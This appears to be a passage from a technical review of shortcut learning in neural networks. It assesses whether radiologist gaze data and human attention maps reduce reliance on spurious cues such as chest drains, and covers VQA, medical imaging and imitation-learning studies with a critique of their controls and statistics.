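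In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on features from MedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and text. They report an AUROC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for patients without, a smaller gap than in the original drain study. The smaller gap may not mean that the classifier relies less on drains, because their breakdown of the test set suggests that they compared patients with drains only to each other, and likewise for patients without drains. That comparison can't show how much a drain raises the score.

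Measuring worst-group accuracy also requires labels showing which patients have drains. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) used an automatic detector that found every drain in its test set and was 97.1% accurate overall, but warns that the labels may still contain errors. Even a low error rate can leave a small group with many mislabelled members. If 50 of 1,000 patients without a pneumothorax have drains, and a detector finds all 50 but also flags 3% of the other 950, more than a third of the "drain" group will have no drain. Detectors also miss drains. When Pedersen and colleagues inspected five X-rays without a pneumothorax, they found drains in three that an automatic detector had labelled as having none.

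### Shifted test sets

A shifted test set changes how often the spurious feature appears with the label. Kina and Petersen's reversed test set is an extreme example. *Slicing Through Bias* made a milder change. Its networks performed differently for men and women on CheXpert, largely because the proportion of patients with drains differed between the sexes. The gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers balanced the test set so that the same proportion of men and women had drains.

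Reversed test sets can also mislead, because a model can score well on them by exploiting the reversal. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this for visual question answering, in which a network chooses an answer to a question about an image. A popular test set, VQA-CP, roughly reverses the frequencies of the answers, so that answers common in training are rare in testing. Teney and colleagues wrote a program that ignored the images and guessed at random, favoring answers that had been rare in training. It got 83% of the yes/no questions right, more than any published method they compared it with. On held-out questions with the original frequencies, it got only 55%.

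Similarly, a network that had learned "a drain means no pneumothorax" would do well on a reversed set of X-rays. Neither rule helps on a balanced set, where drains are equally common with and without the disease. Testing on several mixtures is best.

Researchers can also exploit a reversed set by accident if they use it to tune their method. When Teney and colleagues chose the strength of a simple penalty this way, accuracy on the reversed set rose from 38.8% to 55.4%, but accuracy on ordinary held-out questions fell from 64.7% to 54.2%. Many papers don't show this loss because they report ordinary accuracy for a second network, trained on a more balanced dataset. Researchers should measure both accuracies on the same trained network.

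### Changing the drain in the same image

The most direct test is to add or remove the drain and change nothing else. This is an intervention in the sense of the first section, so differences in patients' illnesses or scanners can't explain a change in the output. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* describes a skin-cancer study in which Winkler and colleagues did this with surgical skin markings and found that adding them could reverse a network's diagnosis.

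Surner and colleagues measure reliance by the disagreement rate, the share of image pairs in which the edit changes the prediction:

$$\delta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i)\neq f(x_i')\big].$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are the same X-ray with and without the drain. The average change in probability is also worth reporting, because a drain that raises the probability of pneumothorax from 0.55 to 0.95 has a large effect without changing the prediction.

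A network that always answers "healthy" has a disagreement rate of zero, so a low rate is informative only if the network is also accurate. Edits can also leave traces, such as a smudge where a drain was erased, and the network may respond to those. Erasing and refilling a similar strip elsewhere in the image shows how much the editing itself affects the network's answers. The result applies only to the edited feature, so a network that ignores drains may have switched to another spurious feature, such as the wires of a heart monitor.

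### When random regions work as well as human ones

Even if one of these tests shows an improvement, the human data may not have caused it. The clearest example comes from visual question answering, where networks often ignore the image and give answers that were common in training, such as "yellow" for the color of a banana.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to correct this with human attention maps. The maps came from an earlier study in which people uncovered parts of a blurred image until they could answer a question. They covered about 6% of the dataset. The method, HINT, measures how sensitive an answer $a$ is to each image region $v_i$ by adding up the gradients for that region's features:

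$$S(a,v_i)=\sum_d\frac{\partial P(a\mid \text{image, question})}{\partial v_{i,d}}.$$

It then penalizes the network for each pair of regions that the network ranks in a different order from people. Accuracy on VQA-CP rose by about 7 points, which Selvaraju and colleagues attributed to better use of the image. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) proposed a looser version called SCR. It penalizes the network if a region that people consider unimportant affects the correct answer more than an important one does, and also if the most influential region supports a wrong answer more strongly than the right one.

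In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated both methods with deliberately bad maps. One version reversed the human scores, so that the least relevant regions became the most important. Others used random scores, either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table shows accuracy on VQA-CP v2, averaged over five runs.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
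|---|---|---|
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The network scored 40.1% without either method, so both methods gained 8 or 9 points, but it made no difference which regions they used. No two versions of a method differed by a statistically significant amount, and any two were both right or both wrong on about 90% or more of the questions.

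Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the gain came from regularization: the extra penalty kept the network from fitting its training data too closely. In VQA-CP, "no" is the more common answer to yes/no questions in training, and "yes" is more common in the test. Any penalty that makes the network answer "no" less often will therefore help. With HINT, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2% on yes/no questions but only from 47.2% to 47.5% on open-ended questions. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. On the standard version of the dataset, where the answer patterns learned in training still hold in the test, accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3%.

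To check this explanation, they tried a penalty that involved no regions at all:

$$L=\mathrm{BCE}(P,A)+\lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(P,\mathbf 0).$$

BCE is the usual yes-or-no loss, summed over all possible answers. The first term rewards the correct answers $A$, and the second pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. Fine-tuning with this loss on a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9%, about the same as the methods that used human attention.

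The human maps had some effect on which regions the network was sensitive to. The correlation between the network's sensitivities and the human scores rose from 0.01 to 0.10 with HINT's human maps, compared with about 0.05 for random maps. But in 70% of HINT's correct answers, the most influential region wasn't among the three most relevant. Reporting only that the maps and the accuracy improved would have suggested that the better maps caused the better accuracy.

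The result doesn't carry over directly to gaze and drains, because the spurious cue in VQA-CP is in the question, so no map of the image can single it out. A drain is in the image, so a good gaze map could in principle steer a network away from it better than a random map could. The random-map control is therefore worth running on X-rays, where it might give a different result.

### Later replies

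*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) showed that human information can pass this kind of control. The method trains the network to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when it sees only unimportant ones, to be insensitive to changes in unimportant regions, and to match the human importance scores. On computer-generated scenes with exact masks, accuracy on a shifted test was 43.8% with the real masks, 36.8% with ordinary training and 33.3% with random masks. Because random masks lowered accuracy, regularization alone can't explain the gain.

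The benefit was smaller with human attention maps on photographs, where the scores were 31.2%, 27.5% and 28.8%. A stronger baseline, trained on random subsets of regions without human data, reached 29.3%, so the human maps added about 2 points, compared with almost 5 for the exact masks. In the same experiments, losses like those of HINT and SCR did not significantly improve on the best baseline.

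Ying and colleagues also found that agreement between a network's map and a human map was associated with correct answers only if the network's map was faithful. They tested faithfulness by keeping or removing the regions that the map marked and measuring the effect on the prediction. Measures of whether a network used the right regions did not help predict its accuracy on shifted data once ordinary accuracy was known, so there seems to be no good substitute for testing the network on shifted data.

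Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, argue that networks can too easily pass even the commonly used shifted tests for the wrong reasons. On one of these tests, a network answered 44.6% of questions correctly, 14.9% by relying on the relevant parts of the image and 29.7% without using the image properly.

A stricter test kept the question but changed the evidence. If the answer was "cat", the researchers replaced the cat with a dog in the image description given to the network, making the right answer "dog". The same type of network scored 40.1% on the original questions and 16.3% on the edited ones, and only 3.7% of its answers were correct without relying on the relevant regions. For X-rays, the equivalent would be to edit the lung and check that the diagnosis changes. Together with removing the drain, this would test whether the network ignores the spurious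 feature and uses the core one.

### Controls for gaze

A control map replaces real gaze with something that shares some of its properties. If the control works as well as gaze, those properties were enough to produce the gain.

| Control | Rival explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Gaze maps shuffled between images | The network only needs to know where people usually look |
| Random masks of equal area | Any restriction on the network helps |
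| A blob in the centre | The network only needs to favor the middle of the image |
| Computed saliency, which marks eye-catching places without knowing the task | Human knowledge of the task adds nothing |
| A baseline with equal training | The gain came from extra training, better tuning or a favorable set of images |
| Several random seeds | The gain was luck |

Shuffling the gaze maps is the most important of these for chest X-rays, because the average gaze map in REFLACX matched the abnormalities almost as well as the gaze on each individual X-ray. If shuffled maps work as well as real ones, researchers could use one average map for every patient and collect far less gaze data.

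How researchers shuffle the gaze maps also matters, because a real map can reveal the diagnosis, particularly when it masks the image. Shuffling only among patients with the same diagnosis preserves this clue, while shuffling among all patients removes it. If the first kind of shuffling works much better, the network may be learning the diagnosis from the shape of the map.

Random masks should have the same total area as the real ones and be about as patchy. Moving or rotating each real mask is an easy way to do this. Scattered single pixels would be a poor control because they would leave both lungs and drains visible.

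Equal training means that the baseline gets the same images, number of updates and amount of tuning. Teney and colleagues noticed that the questions with human attention maps had answer frequencies closer to those of the test set, so extra training on those questions could help even without the maps. Similarly, if the X-rays with gaze data show fewer drains, training longer on them could reduce reliance on drains.

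Tuning the gaze weight can produce an apparent gain by chance. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point and gaze has no effect. The best of nine gaze weights will still beat the average run by about 1.5 points on the images used to choose it. In the final comparison, the averages of five runs of each method would need to differ by about 1.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With one run of each, the difference would need to be nearly 3 points.

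The gain that matters is how much real gaze improves on the best control on images where the drain is misleading. If the baseline scored 55% on those images, shuffled gaze 66% and real gaze 68%, gaze training would have gained 13 points, but only 2 of them would depend on having each image's own gaze. Such controls are practical, as two studies show. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared real gaze with uniform, central and computed maps on a robot, and *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* includes shuffled gaze and no gaze.

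### A checklist for reading a paper

1. Does the paper name a spurious feature and say how often it occurs with each label, in both the training and the test data?
2. Does it give the accuracy and the number of images for each group? A worst-group score from 20 images means little.
3. Which images did the researchers use to choose the gaze weight and decide when to stop training? If they used the shifted test set, the reported gain is probably too high.
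4. Did the same trained network take the ordinary test and the shifted one? A large loss on ordinary or training images suggests the kind of regularization that explained HINT.
5. Does real gaze beat shuffled gaze and random masks, or only a baseline without gaze?
6. Did the baseline train on the same images for as long, with as much tuning?
7. Is the gain large compared with the variation between runs?
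8. Did anyone add or remove the spurious feature in the same image and measure the change in the output?
9. How did the researchers choose the attribution maps they show? Shrestha and colleagues point out that it is possible to find both convincing and unconvincing examples for the same method.

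## Results in medical imaging

In several medical studies, training with gaze data made networks a few points more accurate when training images were scarce. There is much less evidence that gaze reduced reliance on spurious features, and most of it consists of attribution maps.

### Early gains in accuracy

In 2021, Saab and colleagues ran one of the more thorough early comparisons. They trained a standard network, ResNet-50, to find pneumothorax on X-rays, any abnormality on X-rays, and metastases on brain MRI. Their method, Gaze-MTL, trains the network to predict a gaze statistic as a side task. The two other methods train it to match gaze maps. The table shows the average AUROC over ten runs.

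| Training | Pneumothorax | Any abnormality | Brain metastases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and labels only | 0.815 | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Gaze statistic as a side task (Gaze-MTL) | 0.830 | 0.843 | 0.808 |
| Gaze map matching (HM-REG) | 0.789 | 0.831 | 0.776 |
| Gaze map matching (CAM-REG) | 0.783 | 0.829 | 0.653 |

For pneumothorax, the 95% interval is 0.809–0.821 without gaze and 0.825–0.835 with Gaze-MTL, so the gain is probably real. On the other two tasks the intervals overlap. The gains may also be slightly too high, because for each task Saab and colleagues chose the gaze statistic that had helped most in their own comparison. If they compared the three statistics on the test images, some of the gain is due to chance, because they kept the best of three results.

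The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so these figures measure accuracy, not reliance on drains. Saab and colleagues also found that class activation maps overlapped the true pneumothorax 20% more often with Gaze-MTL. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about which features the network uses.

Wang and colleagues had more success with map matching in 2022. Their network graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, and two radiologists supplied 100 gaze maps. Map matching raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 44.7% to 49.9% with 200 training images, and from 60.4% to 62.8% with 1,000. Two larger networks also improved at every training set size.

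Recording gaze took 31% to 60% less time than drawing boxes around the damage, depending on the grade, and was about as useful for training. But using more gaze maps did not reliably help. Going from 100 to 200 lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 64.9% to 61.7% with 1,000 training images, but raised it from 56.7% to 58.6% with 600. Differences of two or three points in this study may therefore be partly noise.

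Gaze also narrowed the gap between accuracy on the training images and on new ones. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that gaze prevents the network from memorizing images. Random maps might do the same, as they did in visual question answering, but the study did not test them. All the knee images came from one research collection, so this study too measured only accuracy.

### Why matching gaze maps can do harm

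In 2024, a second group found that map matching hurt performance on the same pneumothorax X-rays, a set usually called SIIM-ACR. In *Gaze-directed Vision GNN for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Medical Image*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested several gaze methods on this set and on EGD-CXR. The first three rows of the table use the method for knees, which matches the class activation map to gaze. The last row compares a plain vision transformer with EG-ViT, which masks patches the radiologist did not look at.

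| Network | SIIM-ACR, no gaze | SIIM-ACR, gaze | EGD-CXR, no gaze | EGD-CXR, gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.824 | 0.713 | 0.850 | 0.861 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.858 | 0.703 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.861 | 0.727 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| Vision transformer | 0.842 | 0.753 | 0.854 | 0.855 |

Steering with gaze lowered the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.16 on SIIM-ACR and made almost no difference on EGD-CXR. Accuracy alone would have hidden the decline, since the ResNet-101's accuracy on SIIM-ACR rose from 84.4% to 84.8% even though its AUROC fell sharply. About 77% of the SIIM-ACR X-rays show no pneumothorax, so a network that always answered "no" would be about 77% accurate.

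The results from Saab and colleagues fit the same pattern. Their "any abnormality" images are the EGD-CXR images, on which map matching reduced performance the least.

Healthy images are a likely cause of the harm. They make up 77% of the SIIM-ACR X-rays with gaze and 75% of the MRI slices, but only 34% of EGD-CXR. On a healthy image, the gaze loss trains the network to find its evidence wherever the radiologist happened to linger. Wang and colleagues did not have this problem because all 100 of their training maps came from damaged knees. The datasets also differ in their readers, eye trackers and tasks, so this explanation needs testing. A simple test would be to switch off the gaze loss on healthy images and see whether the harm disappears.

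Low resolution may explain why one form of map matching did so badly on metastases (0.653). Each cell in a 7 by 7 attribution map covers 2% of the image, and the metastases cover about 3%, so an error of one cell in the gaze map is enough to point the network at healthy tissue.

A gaze statistic avoids both problems. A radiologist who looks at one spot for a long time has probably seen something abnormal there, and an image is probably healthy if the radiologist doesn't look at any spot for long. The statistic therefore works partly as a second label, which may also show how obvious the disease was.

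How the network uses gaze also seems to matter. For pneumothorax, the most helpful side task was predicting what Saab and colleagues call the "salient region", which appears to be the part of the image that the reader looked at most. This location information raised the AUROC on the same X-rays where map matching lowered it. A side task still lets the network base its diagnosis on places the radiologist never fixated on, which may be why it did no harm here.

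### Claims to have corrected shortcuts

EG-ViT is the best-known attempt to correct shortcuts with gaze. Ma and colleagues tested it on classifying mammograms from the INbreast collection as normal, benign or malignant. It classified 92.8% of the test images correctly, compared with 83.1% for the same transformer without gaze. On SIIM-ACR, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 85.6%, but AUROC fell from 0.745 to 0.741.

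The improvement on mammograms is less impressive than it looks. The test set had 83 images, a fifth of the 416 cropped images, so the two percentages correspond to 77 and 69 correct classifications. A ResNet-50 without gaze classified 76 correctly and had a slightly higher AUROC than EG-ViT (0.946 against 0.942). Transformers tend to perform poorly on small datasets, and gaze brought this one up to the level of an ordinary convolutional network.

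Ma and colleagues used the known position of each mass to crop the images and centered every mass in the test set, but they took crops of healthy breasts from random places. This cropping removes much of the background that gaze was supposed to teach the network to ignore, and it gives an advantage to a network that simply favors the middle of the image. They also split the data by crop rather than by patient, so some test patients may have appeared in the training set.

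To check for reliance on shortcuts, Ma and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps from the two transformers on all 410 mammograms. They judged EG-ViT's map clearly better on 264 (64%). In 151 of these, it moved away from irrelevant places such as the edge of the background, and in the other 113 it concentrated more on the right place. They do not report how many maps got worse, or whether the judge knew which network produced each map. Most of the 410 images were also used for training. If the gaze masks were in place when the maps were made, EG-ViT's maps would tend to avoid the background whatever the network had learned.

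The evaluation did not include a shifted test set. Swapping the backgrounds of the mammograms and counting how often the diagnosis changed would have been a much stronger test.

The study's most informative comparison is between masks that each keep 49 of the image's 196 patches. Some keep the 49 highest-scoring patches wherever they are, and others keep a 7-by-7 block around the peak score. The scores come either from gaze or from the network's own Grad-CAM map.

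| Patches kept | Mammograms correct (of 83) | SIIM-ACR AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All patches | 69 | 0.745 |
| Highest 49 by Grad-CAM | 69 | 0.642 |
| Block around the Grad-CAM peak | 69 | 0.577 |
| Highest 49 by gaze | 77 | 0.741 |
| Block around the gaze peak | 66 | 0.659 |

The Grad-CAM masks are a control because they hide as much of the image as the gaze masks but use no human information. They did not help on mammograms, so masking alone doesn't explain the gain from gaze masks there. On SIIM-ACR, every mask lowered the AUROC, though the scattered gaze mask lowered it only slightly.

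Oddly, the block around the gaze peak did worse than no mask. If gaze helps by showing the network where the mass is, a block covering a quarter of the crop around the most-viewed point should work well. Ma and colleagues suggest that the block cuts off other places the radiologist examined. Alternatively, the scattered mask may reveal the diagnosis, since its patches probably cluster when the radiologist found a mass and spread out when there was none, whereas the block always has the same shape.

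This leak could raise the test score only if the test images had gaze masks too, and Ma and colleagues do not say clearly whether those images were masked. Wu and colleagues describe EG-ViT as guiding training but not testing. If they are right, the leak can't explain the result. Anyone repeating the experiment should report accuracy on unmasked test images. The abstract of Ma and colleagues' 2023 journal version repeats the claim about shortcuts for two imaging datasets but does not mention a shifted test.

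Wu and colleagues' own network, GD-ViG, treats image patches as points in a graph and exchanges information between linked patches. A second network predicts a gaze map from the image, so new patients' images don't require a radiologist's gaze. The predicted map influences which patches get linked. Compared with the same kind of graph network without gaze, GD-ViG raised the AUROC from 0.849 to 0.870 on SIIM-ACR and from 0.857 to 0.886 on EGD-CXR. It therefore avoided the drop in performance that map matching caused on SIIM-ACR.

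The gaze predictor also makes the model larger. Wu and colleagues compared three designs for it but trained all of them on gaze, so their results don't show how much of any benefit comes from gaze and how much from adding a second network. Their evidence about shortcuts is again a set of Grad-CAM images. The highlighted area is the pneumothorax for GD-ViG, but irrelevant places for other networks, including two that use gaze.

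### How many readers, and which ones

GazeRIB, from October 2026, is the largest experiment on which readers' gaze to use. Kittisut and colleagues recorded the gaze of five radiologists and three residents, who each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. They used the two-stage masking method described earlier to train networks to grade lung disease in COVID-19 patients on a four-point scale.

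The researchers trained 910 networks, one for each combination of seven architectures, ten random seeds, and 13 conditions (no gaze, each reader alone, and four panels). The test images came from a separate set of 2,897 X-rays from the same health system. They also tested the networks, without retraining, on two outside collections, where the task was only to tell normal from abnormal.

The main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four grades. F1 combines the share of true cases that a network finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The table shows changes relative to training without gaze, and one AUROC point equals 0.01.

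| Whose gaze | Macro F1, same health system | AUROC, SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA | AUROC, MIMIC-Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader (average of eight) | +1.87 | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three residents | +5.85 | +1.93 | −0.45 |
| Five radiologists | +5.39 | +1.96 | −0.95 |
| Four radiologists, one resident | +5.33 | +2.39 | −0.58 |
| All eight | +7.47 | +4.24 | +0.75 |

Every panel beat the baseline on macro F1 by a statistically significant margin. No single reader did, although two did on AUROC. Most of the benefit came from increasing the number of readers from one to three. Seniority made no visible difference, since three residents did about as well as five radiologists. With a fixed budget, paying a few readers to view the same images seems better than paying one very senior reader.

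Results on the external datasets were mixed. Every panel showed a gain on SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA, a set of 6,054 COVID-19 studies unrelated to SIIM-ACR. On MIMIC-Eye, with 1,938 images, no panel differed significantly from the baseline, and the single-reader average was worse than using no gaze. Kittisut and colleagues did not correct these comparisons for the number of tests.

Improvement on in-house data did not predict improvement on outside data. The radiologist whose gaze raised in-house macro F1 the most, by 3.81 points, ranked last of the eight on both outside datasets, where AUROC fell by 1.55 and 2.37 points. Choosing a radiologist by in-house accuracy could therefore worsen performance on outside data. This radiologist's gaze may have steered networks towards features specific to the home hospital, but the experiment can't confirm that.

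### What else could explain the gains

The comparison with the baseline is not a fair test of gaze. The baseline trained only the final classifier, on features the network had learned from everyday photographs, while every gaze condition first retrained the whole network on X-rays. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that their gains combine the effects of gaze and this extra training. They justify the baseline by saying that retraining a whole network on 80 images usually leads to overfitting, but the gaze conditions also involved retraining the whole network on those 80 images. The study lacks a baseline in which the whole network is retrained on the unmasked X-rays.

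The experiment had no random masks either. Pooling readers changes several things besides the quality of the gaze. Going from one reader to three raises the visible share of the image from 20.6% to 34.0%, so the network sees more of the lungs. Random masks that left the same share visible might also have helped.

Larger panels also supply more training images. The eight readers together produced 5,685 masked images, compared with about 711 for one reader. At 32 images per update, each pass through the data has about 178 updates for the full panel and 22 for one reader. Kittisut and colleagues point out that the five radiologists supplied 68% more images than the three residents, but the network trained on the radiologists' images improved slightly less, which suggests that volume isn't the whole explanation. Volume could still explain the difference between one reader and three. Giving a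 single reader's network the same number of updates as a panel's would test this.

In 2,535 of the 5,685 readings, the screen showed an AI system's heatmap or severity estimate beside the X-ray. The masks from those readings cover only half as much of the image as those from the others. If the AI system relied on a spurious feature, its heatmap could have drawn the readers' eyes to it, and the new networks would then learn from that gaze.

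The gains also depended heavily on the architecture. With all eight readers, a ResNet-18 went from a macro F1 of 32.5 to 47.2. Of the two transformers, Swin stayed at 38 on average, but its standard deviation between runs rose from 6 points to 19. ViT fell from 24.5 to 17.1, and its average recall was then 26%, one point above what it would score by giving every patient the same grade.

On SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA, Swin had the best AUROC of any architecture without gaze (0.768), but this fell to 0.706 with gaze from all eight readers. Kittisut and colleagues think 80 source images are too few for transformers. The study had no unmasked condition, so it isn't clear whether the masks or the full retraining caused the drop.

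Even the improved networks were weak. For telling normal from abnormal X-rays, the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probability, so lower is better) fell from 0.103 without gaze to between 0.085 and 0.087 with a panel. Giving every patient a probability equal to the overall rate of disease would score 0.087. The study also used a fifth of the 2,897 labelled X-rays, nearly 600 images, to decide when to stop training. A hospital with that many extra labelled images might do better to train on them.

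GazeRIB does not identify a spurious feature or measure reliance on one. Testing on outside collections can reveal reliance that testing on the training hospital's own images can't, because features peculiar to that hospital should be less useful elsewhere. But COVID-19 patients in many hospitals have similar tubes and monitor wires, so a network could rely on these and still perform well on the outside collections.

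### A small gaze set and a large archive

Most hospitals that try using gaze will have recordings for only a tiny part of their image archive. *GazeLT* (Bhattacharya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by first training a teacher model on the gaze recordings in EGD-CXR and REFLACX. A student model, an ordinary ResNet-50, then trains on large image collections without gaze while learning to bring its internal features closer to the teacher's.

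One method aimed at rare diseases divides each reading into four equal periods, on the theory that radiologists look at the obvious finding first and notice rarer ones later. In one example, the reader looks first at a partly collapsed lung and then at a hiatal hernia, where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest.

On a version of the NIH's X-ray collection with equal numbers of each disease, average accuracy was 41.0% with gaze and 36.9% for the best method without it. Accuracy on the rarest diseases was 41.7% instead of 30.0%, but accuracy on the common ones was about 3 points lower. On a second large collection, MIMIC-CXR, the average rose from 38.7% to 41.8%. The results were less favorable with the natural mix of diseases. Balanced accuracy (the share of each disease's cases that the network finds, averaged over diseases) rose from 29.4% to 31.5% on the NIH images but fell from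 29.6% to 29.2% on MIMIC-CXR.

The NIH result suggests that gaze recorded on one archive can help a network that learns from another, since all the gaze came from MIMIC-CXR images. But the teacher consists of two modern transformers, and a student often benefits from any strong teacher. Bhattacharya and colleagues compared parts of the gaze-trained teacher with each other. A comparison with the same two transformers trained without gaze would show whether the gaze itself helped.

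Two older gaze methods averaged only 18.7% and 19.3% accuracy on the balanced NIH images. Ordinary training, with neither gaze nor a correction for rare diseases, scored 16.4%, while several methods that corrected for rare diseases without gaze scored above 30%. For this problem, choosing a suitable loss improved accuracy more than adding gaze to an unsuitable one.

Spurious features could plausibly do harm in diagnosing rare diseases, because a network trained on fewer than 100 examples can easily learn a coincidental pattern. But the experiments measured accuracy, so a gain on rare diseases could instead come from learning better features of the disease itself.

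### Comparing published scores

Results on the small gaze datasets vary so much with the training procedure that published scores are hard to compare. GazeGNN, a graph network that takes real gaze as an input, had a published accuracy of 83.2% on EGD-CXR. When Beckmann and Risse retrained it for their 2026 FixationFormer paper, with part of the training data held out for validation, its accuracy averaged 71.0% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The 12-point difference is larger than most of the gains that researchers have attributed to gaze.

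Small test sets add to the uncertainty. The EGD-CXR accuracies in the GD-ViG paper correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 107, which suggests a test set of 107 images. With that many images, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. GD-ViG's lead over the published GazeGNN result, 85.0% to 83.2%, is a difference of two images.

FixationFormer reached high AUROCs of 0.952 on EGD-CXR, 0.915 on SIIM-ACR and 0.853 on REFLACX, using the better of its two versions for each dataset. However, the network receives the radiologist's scan path for every test image, and Beckmann and Risse first trained its image encoder on a large collection of X-rays and reports. Comparing it with GD-ViG, which receives only the test image, would therefore reveal little about which method uses gaze better.

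*Following the Diagnostic Trace* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach of GD-ViG to mouse movements. Its network, VCC-Net, had an accuracy of 88.4% on SIIM-ACR, up from 87.2% for GD-ViG, and both networks had 85.05% on EGD-CXR. VCC-Net also reached 92.4% on a new set of tuberculosis X-rays for which Wu and colleagues had recorded only mouse movements. This could make data collection much cheaper, since no eye tracker is needed. Wu and colleagues report that the network's attention maps agree closely with radiologists' gaze, but a network trained on gaze should achieve this even if it still uses spurious features.

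### Using existing data to test for drains

SIIM-ACR would be a good dataset for testing whether gaze reduces reliance on drains. Its X-rays come from CXR14, where this reliance was first found, and gaze data are available for 1,170 of them. Saab et al., Ma et al. and Wu et al. (GD-ViG) all used these X-rays, but none reported separate results for patients with and without drains.

Saab and colleagues trained a network on labels inferred from gaze alone, without any diagnoses. It found more small pneumothoraces than a network trained on ordinary labels, but fewer large ones. Size is a poor indicator of whether a patient has a drain, though. A drain lets the lung expand again, so a small pneumothorax may be one that doctors have already treated.

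The test set that Saab and colleagues held back has no labels for chest drains. It contains 4,607 X-rays, of which about 1,000 show a pneumothorax. If drains are as common as in the original drain study, about 200 of those patients have none, enough to measure a network's detection rate for patients without drains to within about 7 percentage points. Someone would have to mark the drains, or run an automatic detector and check its output by eye.

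Three networks, trained without gaze, with real gaze and with shuffled gaze, would then be enough for a first answer. The comparison would use the same cut-off for all patients and count how many untreated pneumothoraces each network misses and how often a drain triggers a false alarm in a patient without the disease. Before training, it would be worth outlining the drains on the 268 pneumothorax X-rays that have gaze data, to check that the radiologists looked at the lung edge more than at the drains.

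## Results in games, driving and robot control

Unlike the medical studies, some imitation learning studies have measured reliance on a known spurious feature. Researchers can add a misleading cue to a video game's screen, so they can measure how far the score falls because of it. In these tests, gaze training reduced the drop in score, but most of the drop remained.

### A cue that stops working by itself

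The usual cue is a small number that shows the player's previous action. Players often hold the joystick in one direction for many frames, so the previous action predicts the next one well. If a player repeats the last action in 90% of frames, a network that copies the number will match the player 90% of the time, even on recordings it hasn't seen. But when the network plays the game itself, the number shows the network's own last action, so the network repeats its first move for the whole game.

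The researcher therefore doesn't have to remove the cue for the test. The number stays on the screen, but it is no longer linked to the right action because the network now controls the game. The dashboard light from the first section works the same way, because a network that brakes only after the light comes on never brakes.

De Haan and colleagues showed networks the previous action in three Atari games, as a printed number, and in two simpler control tasks. These networks needed many more demonstrations to do as well as networks that didn't see the previous action, or never caught up. In Pong, the network that saw the number predicted the expert's actions better on held-out recordings but scored lower when it played. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in driving results that Dequan Wang and colleagues had published in 2019. A network that saw the car's past positions predicted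 the demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Their remedy was to find the true causes by intervention:

1. Compress each game image into 30 or 50 numbers, each of which ideally describes one thing, such as the position of the ball.
2. Train a single network to act on any subset of these numbers, by hiding a random selection during training.
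3. Let the network play with different subsets, and use linear regression to estimate which numbers raise the score.

Thirty numbers have about a billion subsets, but the regression fits only one weight per number. In Pong and UpNDown, this method restored the score to that of a similar network trained on compressed images without the cue. In Pong, de Haan and colleagues varied the numbers that the method had rejected, which changed the printed digit but not the ball or paddles.

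This method requires the network to act while it still relies on spurious features, which is harmless in Pong but dangerous in traffic. In another version, the expert says what to do in selected situations, but this did not work on the Atari games. Using gaze requires neither trial runs nor extra questions to the expert, so it could be useful even if it removes less of the problem.

### Gaze-modulated dropout on new roads

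Chen and colleagues used a highway simulator to test gaze-modulated dropout, which keeps more of the network's features where the driver looks. They trained networks on two tracks and tested them on those two and three new ones. On the new tracks, the steering error was 23.5% lower than with uniform dropout when a second network predicted the gaze maps, and 28.3% lower with real gaze. Over all five tracks, the reductions were smaller, at 12.7% and 15.5%, because gaze made little difference on the two training tracks.

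Both kinds of gaze map also beat a fixed blob in the centre of the image, so drivers' habit of looking straight ahead doesn't explain the whole gain. When the network drove by itself on an unfamiliar track, the distance between infractions rose from 0.40 to 0.61 km with other cars on the road and from 0.48 to 0.79 km without them.

The gain appears only on new tracks, as one would expect if the network had stopped relying on the scenery. However, the experiment had no planted spurious cue, and the gaze map still suppresses the scenery at test time, so the network itself may not have learned to ignore it. Chen and colleagues also chose the dropout rates using the average error on all five tracks, including the new ones, so the reported errors are probably slightly too low.

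### The coverage loss and the printed cue

Saran and colleagues tested gaze-based training with the printed cue in 20 Atari games, using 15 minutes of recorded play from each. Adding the cue lowered scores by an average of 47.8% for networks trained without gaze and 34.0% for networks trained with their coverage loss, which penalizes a network for ignoring places where the player looked.

The averages depend heavily on a few games. The network with gaze lost a smaller share of its score than the plain network in 11 games and a larger share in 8. More than half of the difference in the averages comes from Enduro, where the gaze network scored 4.2 without the cue and 8.3 with it, which counts as a 98% gain. Without Enduro, the average loss is 46.6% for the plain network and 40.9% for the gaze network.

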